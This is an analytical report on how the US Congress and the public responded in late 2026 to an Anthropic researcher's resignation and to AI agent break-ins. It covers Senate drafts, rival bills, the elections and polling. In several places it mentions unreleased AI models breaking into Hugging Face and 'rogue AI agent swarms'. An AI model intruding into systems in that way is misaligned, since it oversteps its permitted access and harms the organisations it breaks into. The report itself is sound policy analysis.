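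On September 9, Lehane declared that the window for acting before the elections was open. On September 16, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that it was "essentially shut", although a few senators were still trying to act.

### What the senators were drafting

The bill with the best chance of passing came from Senators John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks. They had not published a text, so the details come from Senate aides and lobbyists who spoke to Reuters, mainly for *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), published on September 11.

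The draft would have given developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care", an obligation to take reasonable precautions. The same obligation has stalled the Kids Online Safety Act. Normally a court decides what was reasonable after somebody has been hurt. That would be a poor way to deal with a catastrophe, so the senators were discussing ways for the government to step in earlier.

Developers would have to design their products to prevent "catastrophic risks". The commerce secretary could ask a company to prove it was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products. If the government judged a model unsafe, it could block the release, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The senators had not decided how much power the government would have, and Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

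In exchange, the federal law would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. One aide gave the example of somebody using an AI system to design a nuclear or biological weapon. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal with such dangers, as does a law that Illinois enacted on July 6, which Anthropic had endorsed.

Whether this trade would have made people safer depends on enforcement. No state law described here lets officials stop a company from releasing a model, so a federal power to do so would have been a large step. But the commerce secretary serves the president and could choose never to ask for proof or send an auditor, and states would have lost their laws either way. The bill could have left people with less protection than before under a president who thinks the danger is invented.

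The draft also dealt with a different danger from the one that worried Coxon. He feared systems that improve themselves until nobody can control them. Cruz described the bill as being about "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which would mostly come from people using AI. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted national laboratories to test models for cyberattacks as well. A power to block releases would not have covered the prototype that broke into Hugging Face, because it was unreleased. If the resignation had shaped the bill, the bill would probably include a clause on self-improving systems or on models used only inside companies, but none of the September reports mentions one.

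### How far the talks had gone before the resignation

The talks were well under way before Coxon left Anthropic. On July 30, forty days before he resigned, Klobuchar said that she and Thune would advance a bill on AI risks "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*).

Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, gives the clearest account of the bill's status two days after the resignation. She describes the bill as "in-the-works" and reports that AI companies and advocacy groups were already giving congressional staff comments on the draft. Three senators are very unlikely to have agreed on a draft, circulated it and collected comments in two days while Congress was out of town.

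Gold also reports that the senators might introduce the bill the following week. That timing matches what Klobuchar had promised in July, so the resignation did not visibly speed up the timetable.

Some accounts reverse the order of events. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, cites Gold's sources for the claim that the resignation largely motivated the bill. Gold's article does not say this. She wrote that Coxon's warning had "jolted awake" some lawmakers, and that the bill already in progress was the only one with a chance before 2027. These two statements are easy to merge, but they support different conclusions about cause.

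Congress was already debating AI legislation three months before Coxon resigned. In early June, two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Altman visited congressional leaders that month to promote OpenAI's proposals, including mandatory government review of models. According to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*, a reporter asked Cantwell whether Congress could pass something in 2026, and she replied, "It's June." She evidently thought too little time remained.

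The resignation could still have raised the bill's chances. Thune and Cruz both spoke publicly about it within a week, and Thune, the majority leader, may find it harder to drop the idea of AI "guardrails" after telling reporters that Congress can put them in place. But on September 11, one day after reporting the bill's momentum, Gold wrote in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) that the negotiators were divided over how far the bill should go.

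### The rival bills

Members who wanted something stronger than the Senate draft, or at least sooner, had other proposals to promote, most of which also predated the resignation.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Status on September 8 | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar | Under negotiation | Duty of care, federal power to block releases, override of some state laws |
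| S. 2938 | Hawley, Blumenthal | Introduced in 2025 | Federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems |
| Secure AI Development Act | Warner | Introduced July 21 | Testing framework for advanced models, voluntary incident reporting |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | Introduced July 23 | Developers must be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Trahan and others | Introduced in July | Federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy advanced models |
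| Pause bill | Sanders, Casar | Not introduced | Pause on advanced AI, ban on superintelligence |

*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the three July bills. The break-ins may not have prompted them. Mark Warner introduced his bill on the day OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, and Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran followed two days later. Bills usually take longer than that to write, so the sponsors had probably started work before the breach, when Congress was worrying about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

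Every bipartisan proposal in the table existed before Coxon resigned. The later proposals came from the left and went much further. Senator Bernie Sanders announced that he and Representative Greg Casar would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, published a five-step plan that included government certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency. The pause is the only proposal in the table that would stop the race Coxon had complained about, but it had very little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

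The older bills gained publicity, the kind of revival Kingdon's theory predicts. Solender (2026) wrote in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the warnings had "breathed new life" into them. Lieu, for example, was promoting his kill switch again and privately pitching a select committee on AI to Democratic leaders.

On September 15, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote on their bill. They cited the break-ins, writing that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubt about the damage agents could do and that industry-led evaluations were not enough. Several cases in which companies' own tests had gone wrong were stronger support for a bill on government testing than a researcher's opinion about extinction would have been.

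The coalition letter of September 16, published by ARI (2026), told senators that the summer's "multi-agent AI incidents and multiple whistleblower accounts" together demanded a strong response. Twenty organisations and five individuals signed it, including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. At a minimum, the letter asked for binding safety standards set by government, mandatory independent audits of advanced models, and freedom for states to go further than the federal rules. The request on state rules conflicted directly with the Senate draft.

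The signatories relied on the incidents more than on the whistleblowers. They mentioned the whistleblowers' accounts once, in the opening argument, but cited the incidents again when they argued for audits and complained about the companies' secrecy. They listed whistleblower protection as one of several other measures that merited attention, not as part of the minimum they asked for. In 2024, departures from OpenAI had led fairly directly to whistleblower clauses. Two years later, the campaigners had evidence of actual intrusions and could ask for more.

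The two influences can be separated only roughly, because the resignation came just seven weeks after OpenAI's admission, and Coxon's warning would have sounded more far-fetched without that admission. Reporters credited Coxon and his colleagues with the sudden rush of statements, while the people who wrote formal letters argued mainly from the break-ins.

### Arguments over whether to act

Supporters of a bill could point out that the industry was asking for one. "Everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated," said Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, who thought this much simpler than fixing the federal deficit. Lehane asked for "meaningful action over policy perfection". But a company can support regulation in general and still resist the provisions that would restrict it most. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, a summary of a Punchbowl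 story that appears to date from October, reports that the three senators were close to proposing their bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The company wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks, but objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to obtain injunctions (orders to stop doing something). People who all wanted a law also disagreed with one another, which Landsman's remark leaves out.

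Opponents talked mostly about competition with China. Johnson said on September 13 that Congress should "not smother American innovation". Trump went further the next day, calling the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". He wrote that President Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, and that AI and data centres would become the greatest engine of economic development in history. His description of China is exaggerated, because Chinese law already requires companies to register public chatbots with the authorities, though those rules mainly control what the chatbots say.

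The competitive argument is stronger against a pause than against the Senate draft. If only American companies paused, Chinese ones could catch up. Coxon said the same reasoning kept researchers working. Testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon takes much less time than a pause. Thune made roughly this point when he told reporters that Congress could guard against the most serious threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead". He is a Republican leader who rarely contradicts the president on regulation, so his view is better evidence of a possible compromise than any Democrat's.

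Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, apparently meaning that the calls made no sense. But executives who each fear losing a race might sensibly want a rule that slows everyone, since any company that slowed down alone would fall behind. A sceptic could reply that large companies sometimes welcome rules that small competitors can't afford to follow, though both explanations may be true of the same company.

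Other doubts concerned Coxon himself. The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. The lawmaker still thought that Congress needed a better understanding of AI. The objection is partly reasonable, because Coxon made a prediction that nobody can check in advance. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent is also a personal judgement, not the output of a model or an experiment. The endorsements did establish that the belief was sincere and that people with detailed knowledge of the technology held it.

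Some conservatives questioned the story behind the resignation. In *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, published on the website Townhall on September 10, Bolt (2026) wrote that the story had become "a lot more complicated", and the site tagged the article "AI fearmongering". Coxon gave up shares in a company that was preparing to go public, which makes money an unlikely motive and the warning more credible.

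That may be why his resignation caused more alarm than a much larger protest six weeks earlier. In late July, more than 1,100 researchers and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had asked the American government to support international work on ways to slow AI development if necessary. The signatories kept their jobs and stated in their petition that they were not calling for a pause. Coxon was blunter, and he spoke after two more companies had admitted to break-ins, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of resigning.

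Coxon's timing is harder to interpret. Birkland's definition excludes events that advocates plan for political advantage, and Coxon resigned six days before Congress returned, when Klobuchar had promised to advance a bill. If he chose the date for that reason, his resignation was partly a campaign event. There is no evidence that he did, and people often leave jobs or publish something important in the first week after Labor Day.

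### The stall

Klobuchar was still negotiating on September 19. KFGO's *Amy Klobuchar pushing bipartisan AI safety bill* (2026) described a proposal that would require developers to assess and report serious risks and take steps to prevent harm. Ten days later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz and Klobuchar both said there would be no committee action before the elections. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz explained. He said he was frustrated that a committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the elections and the new Congress.

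His statement also corrects some outlets' description of Cruz as a co-sponsor of an introduced bill. Cruz was one of the bill's negotiators, but senators had not yet introduced it. Gold described an unreleased draft on September 10, both of Rozen's reports described a proposal still under debate, and on September 29 it was unclear whether the senators could introduce anything before the elections. The usual measures of legislative attention would therefore have missed the month's most important AI safety bill.

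The calendar was part of the problem, as the House was due to sit for only one week before the elections and the Senate for three. But Congress can move quickly when a bill is ready and its leaders agree, as the Senate did after the WorldCom scandal. In September 2026, the senators had no agreed text, and Trump had indicated that he would not sign one. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had reported two weeks before the stall that consensus was elusive and that the president remained opposed to regulation.

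Trump's opposition probably gave Republicans less reason to compromise, because they would have taken a political risk for a bill he might veto. Democrats also had a reason to wait. Many were already talking about dealing with AI in 2027 if they won a majority, and Joe Morelle of New York wanted to make it a top priority for the next Congress. A party that expects to gain seats can hope for a better bargain later, particularly when the current one would cancel state laws that its own governors have signed. This is an inference from the two parties' incentives, and none of the negotiators gave it as the reason.

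At the end of the month, Democrats tried to pass a separate bill to create an AI Safety Board. They asked the Senate to approve it by unanimous consent, the shortcut Blumenthal had tried for the Kids Online Safety Act, and Cruz objected. One objection is enough to block such a request, so the attempt doesn't show how many senators supported the board. It put Cruz in an awkward position, since he was blocking one AI safety bill while saying he wanted to move forward with another. He may have wanted to keep the subject within the talks he was helping to lead.

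In *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, Belmore (2026) reports that Warner promised to keep pushing the bill and that the Senate passed two of his other bills, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the tax agency. The Senate could evidently still pass bills that week that nobody objected to, which is another sign that lack of time was not the only obstacle.

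On the day Cruz objected, Trump and AI executives signed a voluntary, non-binding accord. It fitted his view that the government needed no new powers. Two weeks earlier, the coalition had warned senators that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The accord's connection to Coxon is as doubtful as the Senate draft's, because the White House had been in advanced talks with AI companies about voluntary safety standards since at least July 1 and had reportedly sent them a draft by July 27.

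## What remained of the September response by December 2026

The rush in Congress that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic lasted between one and three weeks. AI became a major subject in the Senate again in November, but mainly because Democrats had won control of both chambers. By early December there was no new federal law on AI safety, though there were several drafts and proposals, some of which addressed what Coxon had warned about.

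### How long the attention lasted

Calculating a half-life requires weekly counts of coverage or searches, and no suitable series for autumn 2026 appears to be public. The most widely quoted figure is the number of views of Coxon's post on X, which Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) put at over 115 million on September 9, a day after he resigned. This gives an idea of the peak, but it cannot show how quickly people lost interest, because a running total of views can only rise.

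Searches for superintelligence have a different problem as a measure of fear of AI, because they would have included people looking up President Trump's new name for the technology. Trump began calling AI "super intelligence" that autumn. In mid-October, Cawley (2026), in *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA*, reported that American searches for the phrase had tripled while interest in "AI" was falling.

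Dated events in Congress are a cruder guide.

| Date | Days after the resignation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 10 | 2 | Senators might introduce a bipartisan bill the following week |
| September 16 | 8 | The window for acting before the elections is "essentially shut" |
| September 29 | 21 | The negotiators say their talks are at a standstill |
| October 7 | 29 | The senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee publishes her own framework |
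| November 3 | 56 | Democrats win both chambers |
| November 19 | 72 | AI becomes a central issue in the contest for Senate majority leader |
| December 1 | 84 | Democrats choose Chuck Schumer as majority leader |

The push for a law before the elections therefore lasted at least 8 days and at most 21. By the Senate's last week before the elections, the only AI measure with a plausible chance was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). This duration is not a half-life, because the approaching recess would have cut the effort short even if members had stayed alarmed.

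We can also assume a half-life and calculate how much of the excess attention should have been left. With a half-life of H weeks, the share remaining after t weeks is 2^(−t/H). November 19 was 10.3 weeks after the resignation. A half-life of two weeks, towards the upper end of the likely range for Altman's dismissal, would have left about 3 percent of the excess by then. A half-life of six weeks, roughly the upper limit for the dismissal, would have left about 30 percent.

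Senators were probably paying more attention to AI in mid-November than the 3 percent of the September surge that the formula predicts. The comparison is loose because the figures for the dismissal came from television coverage. Still, a quiet October followed by a busy November looks more like two separate peaks than one slow decline, and the formula does not apply when attention rises again.

### Congress after the elections

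Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar do not appear to have introduced their AI safety bill by early December. Cruz had said in September that a committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, but the elections gave Democrats less reason to want one. In January Thune will lose control of the Senate's timetable and Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee. Democrats can then write their own bill instead of accepting a compromise that overrides state laws.

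On October 7, Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, released a framework that would give the federal government a role in testing AI systems (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). The same day, a House Democrat circulated a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* covers both proposals). During the September talks, Cantwell had wanted government laboratories to test models, so her framework continued an existing position. The liability draft dealt with compensation after an injury, which would do little about the extinction Coxon feared.

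AI then became an issue in the contest to lead Senate Democrats, in which Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Schumer, the longtime leader. At a news conference on November 19, Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards, legal liability for AI companies, and changes to Senate procedure so that powerful companies could not hold up bills indefinitely. "We need a Senate that's equal to the AI age," he said (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*).

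John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both candidates that day asking for a "day-one plan" on AI. In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026), he asked for independent evaluation of AI systems, protection against cyberattacks and biological threats, and clear rules for companies. He also suggested that the Senate consider banning "Recursive Self-Improvement", in which AI systems make themselves more capable without people in control.

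The last suggestion may be the clearest trace of the September warnings. Coxon had resigned over the race to build such systems, the September Senate draft apparently did not cover them, and ten weeks later Hickenlooper suggested a ban. But he did not mention Coxon, Anthropic or any resignation. He referred only to "AI experts", and he could have picked up the idea elsewhere, since executives at AI companies had been giving similar warnings.

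In his reply, Van Hollen proposed mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, citing recent cyber disruptions and hacking by AI, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). His reasons had more to do with harm that had already happened, like the summer's break-ins, than with a researcher's prediction.

Schumer won on December 1, with twelve senators voting for Van Hollen (Lee, 2026, *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer*). The two men also differed on how aggressive the party should be and on the filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block most bills unless 60 vote to proceed, so the result should not be read as a vote against AI rules. The leadership team listed in *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team* (Stanton, 2026) includes several people with a record on AI. Brian Schatz, the next majority whip, led the 2024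 letter to OpenAI about its exit agreements. Mark Warner, who promised in September to keep pushing for an AI Safety Board, will be vice chair of the conference, and Bernie Sanders, who wants to pause advanced AI, will remain chair of outreach.

The result still matters for AI law because Van Hollen wanted to change the filibuster rules. Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold up to 56 Senate seats. If the rules stay as they are, even 56 Democrats would need four Republicans to pass an ordinary bill. To override a Trump veto, they would need 11 Republicans and a two-thirds majority in the House. The elections therefore changed which bills will get a hearing more than they changed which bills can become law.

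Democratic majorities in Congress may affect investigations more than legislation, because an inquiry doesn't need the president's signature. From January, Democratic committee chairs in both chambers will be able to seek subpoenas for documents such as the agents' logs that OpenAI did not give Greg Casar in August.

### The select committee on AI

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI in the week Coxon resigned. A chamber sets up a select committee for a particular subject, outside its normal committees. Solender listed his proposal among the responses to the warnings, so it is one of the few with a fairly direct connection to them.

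Solender's sources said the proposed committee had wide support in the House too, though some members worried that it would take subjects away from their own committees. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, had not decided whether to create it if his party won. The anonymous Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong still supported it, because other committees' staff would not have to learn about AI. A proposal is more likely to last if it also appeals to people who reject the warning behind it, but a committee created for other reasons might not make that warning its main subject.

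Some senators still supported a Senate select committee on AI after the September talks stalled. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico backed the idea on September 29, the day the stall became public, according to Keith's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (2026). In his November letter, Hickenlooper asked for a committee with its own "power and resources." The next day, the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating how to establish guardrails quickly in the next Congress. Van Hollen preferred a joint committee of both chambers.

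Elissa Slotkin of Michigan also wants a joint committee, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. That committee had the unusual power to draft bills and send them to both chambers, whereas many select committees can only investigate and recommend. Critics later accused it of promoting the nuclear industry it was supposed to oversee, and Congress abolished it in 1977. An AI committee could develop the same problem if its members came to depend on AI companies for expertise.

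By early December neither chamber had created a committee. The elections improved the odds, since Jeffries's decision depended on winning a majority and each chamber can set up a select committee without the president's approval. But Schumer's record is a reason for caution. In 2023, as majority leader, he organised off-the-record meetings on AI for senators, who spent months studying the subject without agreeing on a bill. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call these closed meetings a consequential mistake and want the next round of work done in public. However, they run an organisation that campaigns for transparency, and secrecy was probably not the main reason Congress failed to pass a broad AI safety law.

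A committee might also spend little time on catastrophic risk. Legislators find it easier to agree to study many issues than to choose among them, and Senator Gallego's office says the committee would examine jobs, children, consumers, privacy, civil rights, elections, critical infrastructure and energy, as well as national security.

### What the campaign was about

AI was a major issue in the midterm elections, but it is less clear that AI safety was. Hickok and Rotenberg cite exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about electricity bills and one afraid of extinction would both have given that answer.

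Data centres were probably the larger part. Fortune (2026) reports that opinion turned against them in February and March, when three separate polling efforts found majority opposition for the first time. Coxon resigned about half a year later. The article partly attributes the reach of his post to this existing anger, which the researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 could not draw on.

Hickenlooper's account of what Americans wanted gives a similar impression. He mentioned young people's first jobs, families' energy bills and farmers' water before he came to catastrophic risks. Sanders told CNN that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country", but he was arguing for his own proposal to pause AI. To settle the matter, someone would need to count campaign advertisements about safety separately from those about jobs and data centres.

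If most of the electoral pressure was about data centres, Congress could respond without passing anything on AI safety. Cheaper electricity for households would satisfy many of the same voters. But members who have learned that AI as an issue can decide votes may be more willing to spend time on the whole subject.

### Robinson, Bengio and a lawsuit

New events also kept the subject in the news. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). Robinson's criticism came from what he had seen at OpenAI, so it did not depend on Coxon's. It may have been more useful to an investigator, since he knew how the company prepared the documents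 it uses to reassure outsiders.

Robinson's departure does not seem to have caused another rush of statements in Congress. Members were away campaigning, which may be the whole explanation. Birkland suspects that events lose their power as they become more common, and that may also have happened here, because Robinson was at least the second prominent critic to leave a leading AI company within about a month.

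On October 8, a month after Coxon resigned, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which urged others to do what Coxon had done. The resignation very likely helped him find an audience. But Bengio had been warning about advanced AI since 2023, and he was addressing employees instead of legislators.

If staff followed his advice and left, later warnings could be weaker, because fewer insiders like Evan Hubinger would remain to back them up. Former staff soon stop learning what their company is doing, and if many people leave together in response to a public appeal, their departures will look more like a campaign than a focusing event. But the companies might find a large loss of skilled staff harder to ignore than a petition.

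On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and quoted the companies' leaders on the threat to humanity.

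The September statements gave the plaintiffs new material of this kind, but executives had been saying similar things for years. Public Citizen had also called for an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in August. It could have sued without Coxon, though perhaps not as soon.

The case is weak because, since 2004, private plaintiffs under California's main unfair competition law have had to show that they lost money or property, which is difficult when the harm is a future catastrophe. Even a weak case can keep an issue in the news, because courts follow their own timetable and each filing or ruling gives reporters something new to write about. The European Commission's inquiries into the summer's break-ins had the same effect, but they depended on the break-ins, not on the resignation.

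### Less visible traces

House Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran are launching an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes as the first devoted to the safety and security risks of advanced AI. A caucus is voluntary and cannot hold official hearings or approve bills, but its members can agree on legislative text before a crisis instead of during one. Moran was already sponsoring the AI Kill Switch Act in July, so his interest in the subject did not begin with Coxon.

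The companies' behaviour is harder to interpret. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects "an intense time for AI legislation" and says he will argue for strong rules in Washington and the states, but his company's objections reportedly helped to put the Senate draft on hold. Thomas Massie, a Republican leaving the House, responded that technology executives write the rules for their own industry and fund the politicians who pass them. "I don’t think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote. The voluntary accord that companies signed in September does not address his objection, because nobody can enforce it.

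It is too early to expect much from the states. California's newly elected legislature does not convene until December 7, so its members could not yet have introduced bills for 2027. A bill regulating self-improving systems or models that companies use only internally would be the best sign that the events of September influenced them. Another bill on chatbots and children would be weaker evidence, because that work began well before Coxon resigned.

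### Fading attention or preparation for the next event

Attention collapsed quickly in September, which favours the view that it simply decayed, as Downs's cycle predicts. Robinson's resignation drew less attention than Coxon's. When senators returned to AI in November, they had just won an election in which voters were angry about data centres, and Van Hollen cited hacking. On this reading, AI would have been on the Democrats' agenda for 2027 even if Coxon had not resigned.

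The other view is that September left proposals that policymakers could take up after a later event. The best evidence is the select committee, which Gallego proposed during the rush and other senators were still requesting ten weeks later. Hickenlooper's suggested ban on AI self-improvement is also hard to explain as a response to concerns about data centres or hacking. These proposals survived while Congress was away and the news had turned to other subjects, as one would expect if Birkland is right that events can have effects after public interest fades.

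The evidence suggests that the alarm itself faded, though it seems likely to have had some lasting influence on what senators now propose. But after a later crisis, Congress would have less ready to pass than it did after the WorldCom scandal in 2002, when a finished bill was waiting for a vote. In December 2026, senators have a stalled draft, a framework from Cantwell and a proposed committee that has not yet been set up. Sponsors whose bills lapse in January can reintroduce them the same week, but they will still have to agree on a single bill.

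## Public opinion before and after the events

Most Americans were worried about AI and wanted more regulation of it well before the break-ins and Jacob Coxon's resignation in 2026. Later polls show fairly small changes in both attitudes, but a larger change in the priority people gave AI. Between August and October, the share of Americans who put AI among their top five issues for the president and Congress nearly doubled, to 21 percent.

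Public worry about AI, support for regulating it, and the salience of the issue can change separately, so each needs its own before-and-after comparison. Differences in how pollsters word their questions can change a result more than any event does, so the best evidence of change comes from questions that one pollster has repeated in the same words.

### Polls during the OpenAI crisis

The polling company YouGov has asked Americans since 2023 how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It ran one of these surveys on November 20, 2023, the Monday after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, when most of the company's employees were threatening to leave. In that survey, 43 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023), compared with 46 percent in April (YouGov, 2023).

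| Interviews | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| November 20, 2023 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| November 27 to December 3, 2024 | | | 36% |
| March 31 to April 2, 2026 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

The three-point drop is about as large as sampling error alone could produce. The crisis evidently did not cause a sudden rise in fear of extinction, which is unsurprising because the board had given no details of its reasons and people had had only a weekend to hear the news. A delayed effect is possible, but MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports even lower concern a year later, with a figure that appears to come from the same series.

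By spring 2026, concern was back at 45 percent, almost the same as three years earlier (YouGov, 2026). The departures from OpenAI, the chatbot deaths and the Grok scandal had all happened in between.

Answers about extinction risk can depend on how the question is asked. In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 people how concerned they were about human extinction in general, and 43 percent said they were at least somewhat concerned. It then named nine possible causes, and 46 percent were concerned about extinction by AI. Logically, nobody should worry more about one cause of extinction than about extinction itself. YouGov concluded that mentioning a cause makes people more likely to express concern. AI ranked fifth of the nine, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change.

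The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that advocates policies to prevent AI catastrophes, asked 1,238 registered voters about the crisis on November 29 and 30, about a week after Altman's return. In AIPI's *New Poll*, 59 percent thought the "leadership chaos at OpenAI" increased the need for government regulation, while 13 percent thought it reduced the need.

This result does not show that the crisis changed anyone's mind. AIPI had no earlier result to compare it with, and voters who already wanted regulation could have been repeating that view. If the question used the word "chaos", it also encouraged a particular answer. But the result suggests that few voters took the crisis as proof that OpenAI's internal checks worked, which the company could have argued, as defenders of nuclear power did after Three Mile Island. AIPI acknowledged in its announcement that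 AI was less salient than other political issues.

### March and September 2026

*The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll from March, found that 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In Quinnipiac's poll of the same name that September, 53 percent did. In both polls, 34 percent expected more good than harm.

The September interviews took place from the 24th to the 27th, more than two weeks after Coxon resigned and two months after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Neither event appears to have made people more pessimistic about AI in their own lives. The larger change came earlier. In April 2025, 44 percent expected more harm than good, and that figure rose by 11 points before Anthropic announced Mythos and before any company admitted to a break-in.

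Over the same year, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 percent, which may explain much of the change. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), published three weeks before Coxon resigned, also describes a worry that had been growing for years.

However, a question about daily life could miss a new fear of catastrophe. Someone who finds a chatbot useful at work might still have been alarmed by Coxon. In September, Quinnipiac found that 73 percent of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, but it does not seem to have asked this in March. In March, 80 percent were very or somewhat concerned about AI in general. Because the questions differed, the seven-point gap does not show that concern fell.

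Quinnipiac's 73 percent is also far above YouGov's 45 percent from the spring, but it would be just as wrong to attribute that difference to the events of the summer. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, while YouGov asked whether it "will cause" extinction, a much stronger claim. Quinnipiac also interviewed people by telephone and had very few undecided answers, whereas 18 percent of respondents to YouGov's online survey chose the "not sure" option.

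In September, Quinnipiac also asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm or about autonomous agents doing harm. Fifty-two percent said humans and 33 percent said agents, so most people still seemed to worry more about misuse, even after the companies' agents had been in the news for two months. The Senate's draft bill also mainly addressed misuse.

### Liberals became more worried

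A stable national average can hide changes among political groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while concern among conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. The gap between the two groups grew from 3 points to 17.

The increase may not be connected with Coxon's resignation on September 8, because the interviews could have come before or after it. YouGov numbers its articles, and this one falls between its reports on the polls of August 28 to 31 and September 18 to 21, so YouGov probably published it in September. Without the interview dates, the 61 percent is not evidence about the resignation's effect on opinion.

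The national figures give a rough idea of when concern rose among liberals. About a quarter of Americans call themselves liberal, so a 19-point rise among them should raise the national figure by about 5 points. But in early April 2026 the national figure was 45 percent, within the range for 2023. Either most of the increase among liberals came later, or other groups had become less concerned by then. The first explanation would fit an effect from Mythos or the break-ins, but the evidence is weak because the April poll had a margin of error of 3.8 points.

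Other polls show that Democrats were already more worried than Republicans before the summer, at least by some measures. In March, Quinnipiac found that 49 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans were "very concerned" about AI. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found a smaller gap, 46 to 37 percent, on whether any technology would end humanity. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks of AI "very serious" in a poll from September 18 to 21. These questions differ too much to show whether the gap grew.

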